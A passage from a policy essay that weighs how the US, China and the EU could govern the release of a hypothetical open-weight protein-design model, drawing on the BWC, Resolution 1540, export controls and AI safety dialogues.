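Weapons law makes the subject harder to share than they acknowledge, because a good test includes correct answers to dangerous questions. Sending those answers to China could breach US export rules or, on nuclear subjects, the law on Restricted Data. As long as they left out the answers, the experts could still compare how they recruit testers, how they measure how much a model helps a beginner, and how they check whether users can remove its safeguards.

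The exchange is the more realistic of the two positions on what Washington and Beijing might do next year. But it would also leave developers free to ignore whatever the experts learned, so there is no reason to expect it to change how a careless company behaves.

### A test case: releasing an open-weight biology model

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has trained a model that is unusually good at designing proteins and predicting how changes to a virus affect it. Vaccine researchers want the model, and the company plans to publish the weights. The United States, the EU and China want to agree on what the company must do before it does, so they need to settle which models the rule covers, what tests the company runs, what result would stop the release and who sees the evidence.

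The BWC offers a legal basis for such a rule, since its parties could declare at the 2027 review conference that Article IV, the duty to prevent biological weapons work, requires some check before release. Testers could use the convention's definition to identify what they are trying to prevent, but it would first have to be turned into a technical standard, and the convention has no scientific body to do that. Governments that rely on free models could also object under Article X that the check hampered peaceful research. The rest of weapons law helps even less, because Resolution 1540's controls on related materials and American and Chinese export controls are all unlikely to cover the published weights.

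The AI agreements at least cover the right subject. The Bletchley signatories, including China, accepted that developers should test powerful models, and Bessent's plan to compare methods for testing models "before their release" is almost exactly what is needed. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the two countries should work together to make open models safer, which they call an unsolved technical problem. But they warn the United States not to use the talks to press China to restrict open models. Nearly all Chinese models are open, and Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies. It would also be awkward for Washington, since the AI Action Plan promotes American open models for their "geostrategic value".

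This leaves room for agreement on methods. Experts from both countries could recommend that a developer leave data on human viruses out of the training set, as the developers of Evo 2 did, and then check whether further training easily restores the missing abilities. Neither step requires the company to keep its weights secret. It is harder to agree on which results should stop a release. Without that agreement, the start-up could find that its model makes a dangerous virus easier to design, record the finding as recommended and publish the weights anyway. The Biden–Xi method works badly here because it relies on each government already wanting the restriction.

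Of the three, the EU comes closest to setting a point at which companies must stop, because those that sign its Code of Practice may not proceed with a model while its risk is unacceptable. But the start-up's model is probably too specialised for those rules to apply, and the EU is not part of the US–China dialogue.

Neither the treaties nor the AI talks are therefore enough for this task. The BWC could create a duty but lacks the technical standard. The dialogue could produce one, but no developer would have to follow it. Washington and Beijing could link the standard to the treaties by publishing a list of recommended tests together with the Seoul statement's sentence on the CWC, the BWC and Resolution 1540. China has already accepted all three instruments, and the EU has signed the statement. Agreeing on which test result would oblige the company in Hangzhou to keep its weights private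 would take much longer.
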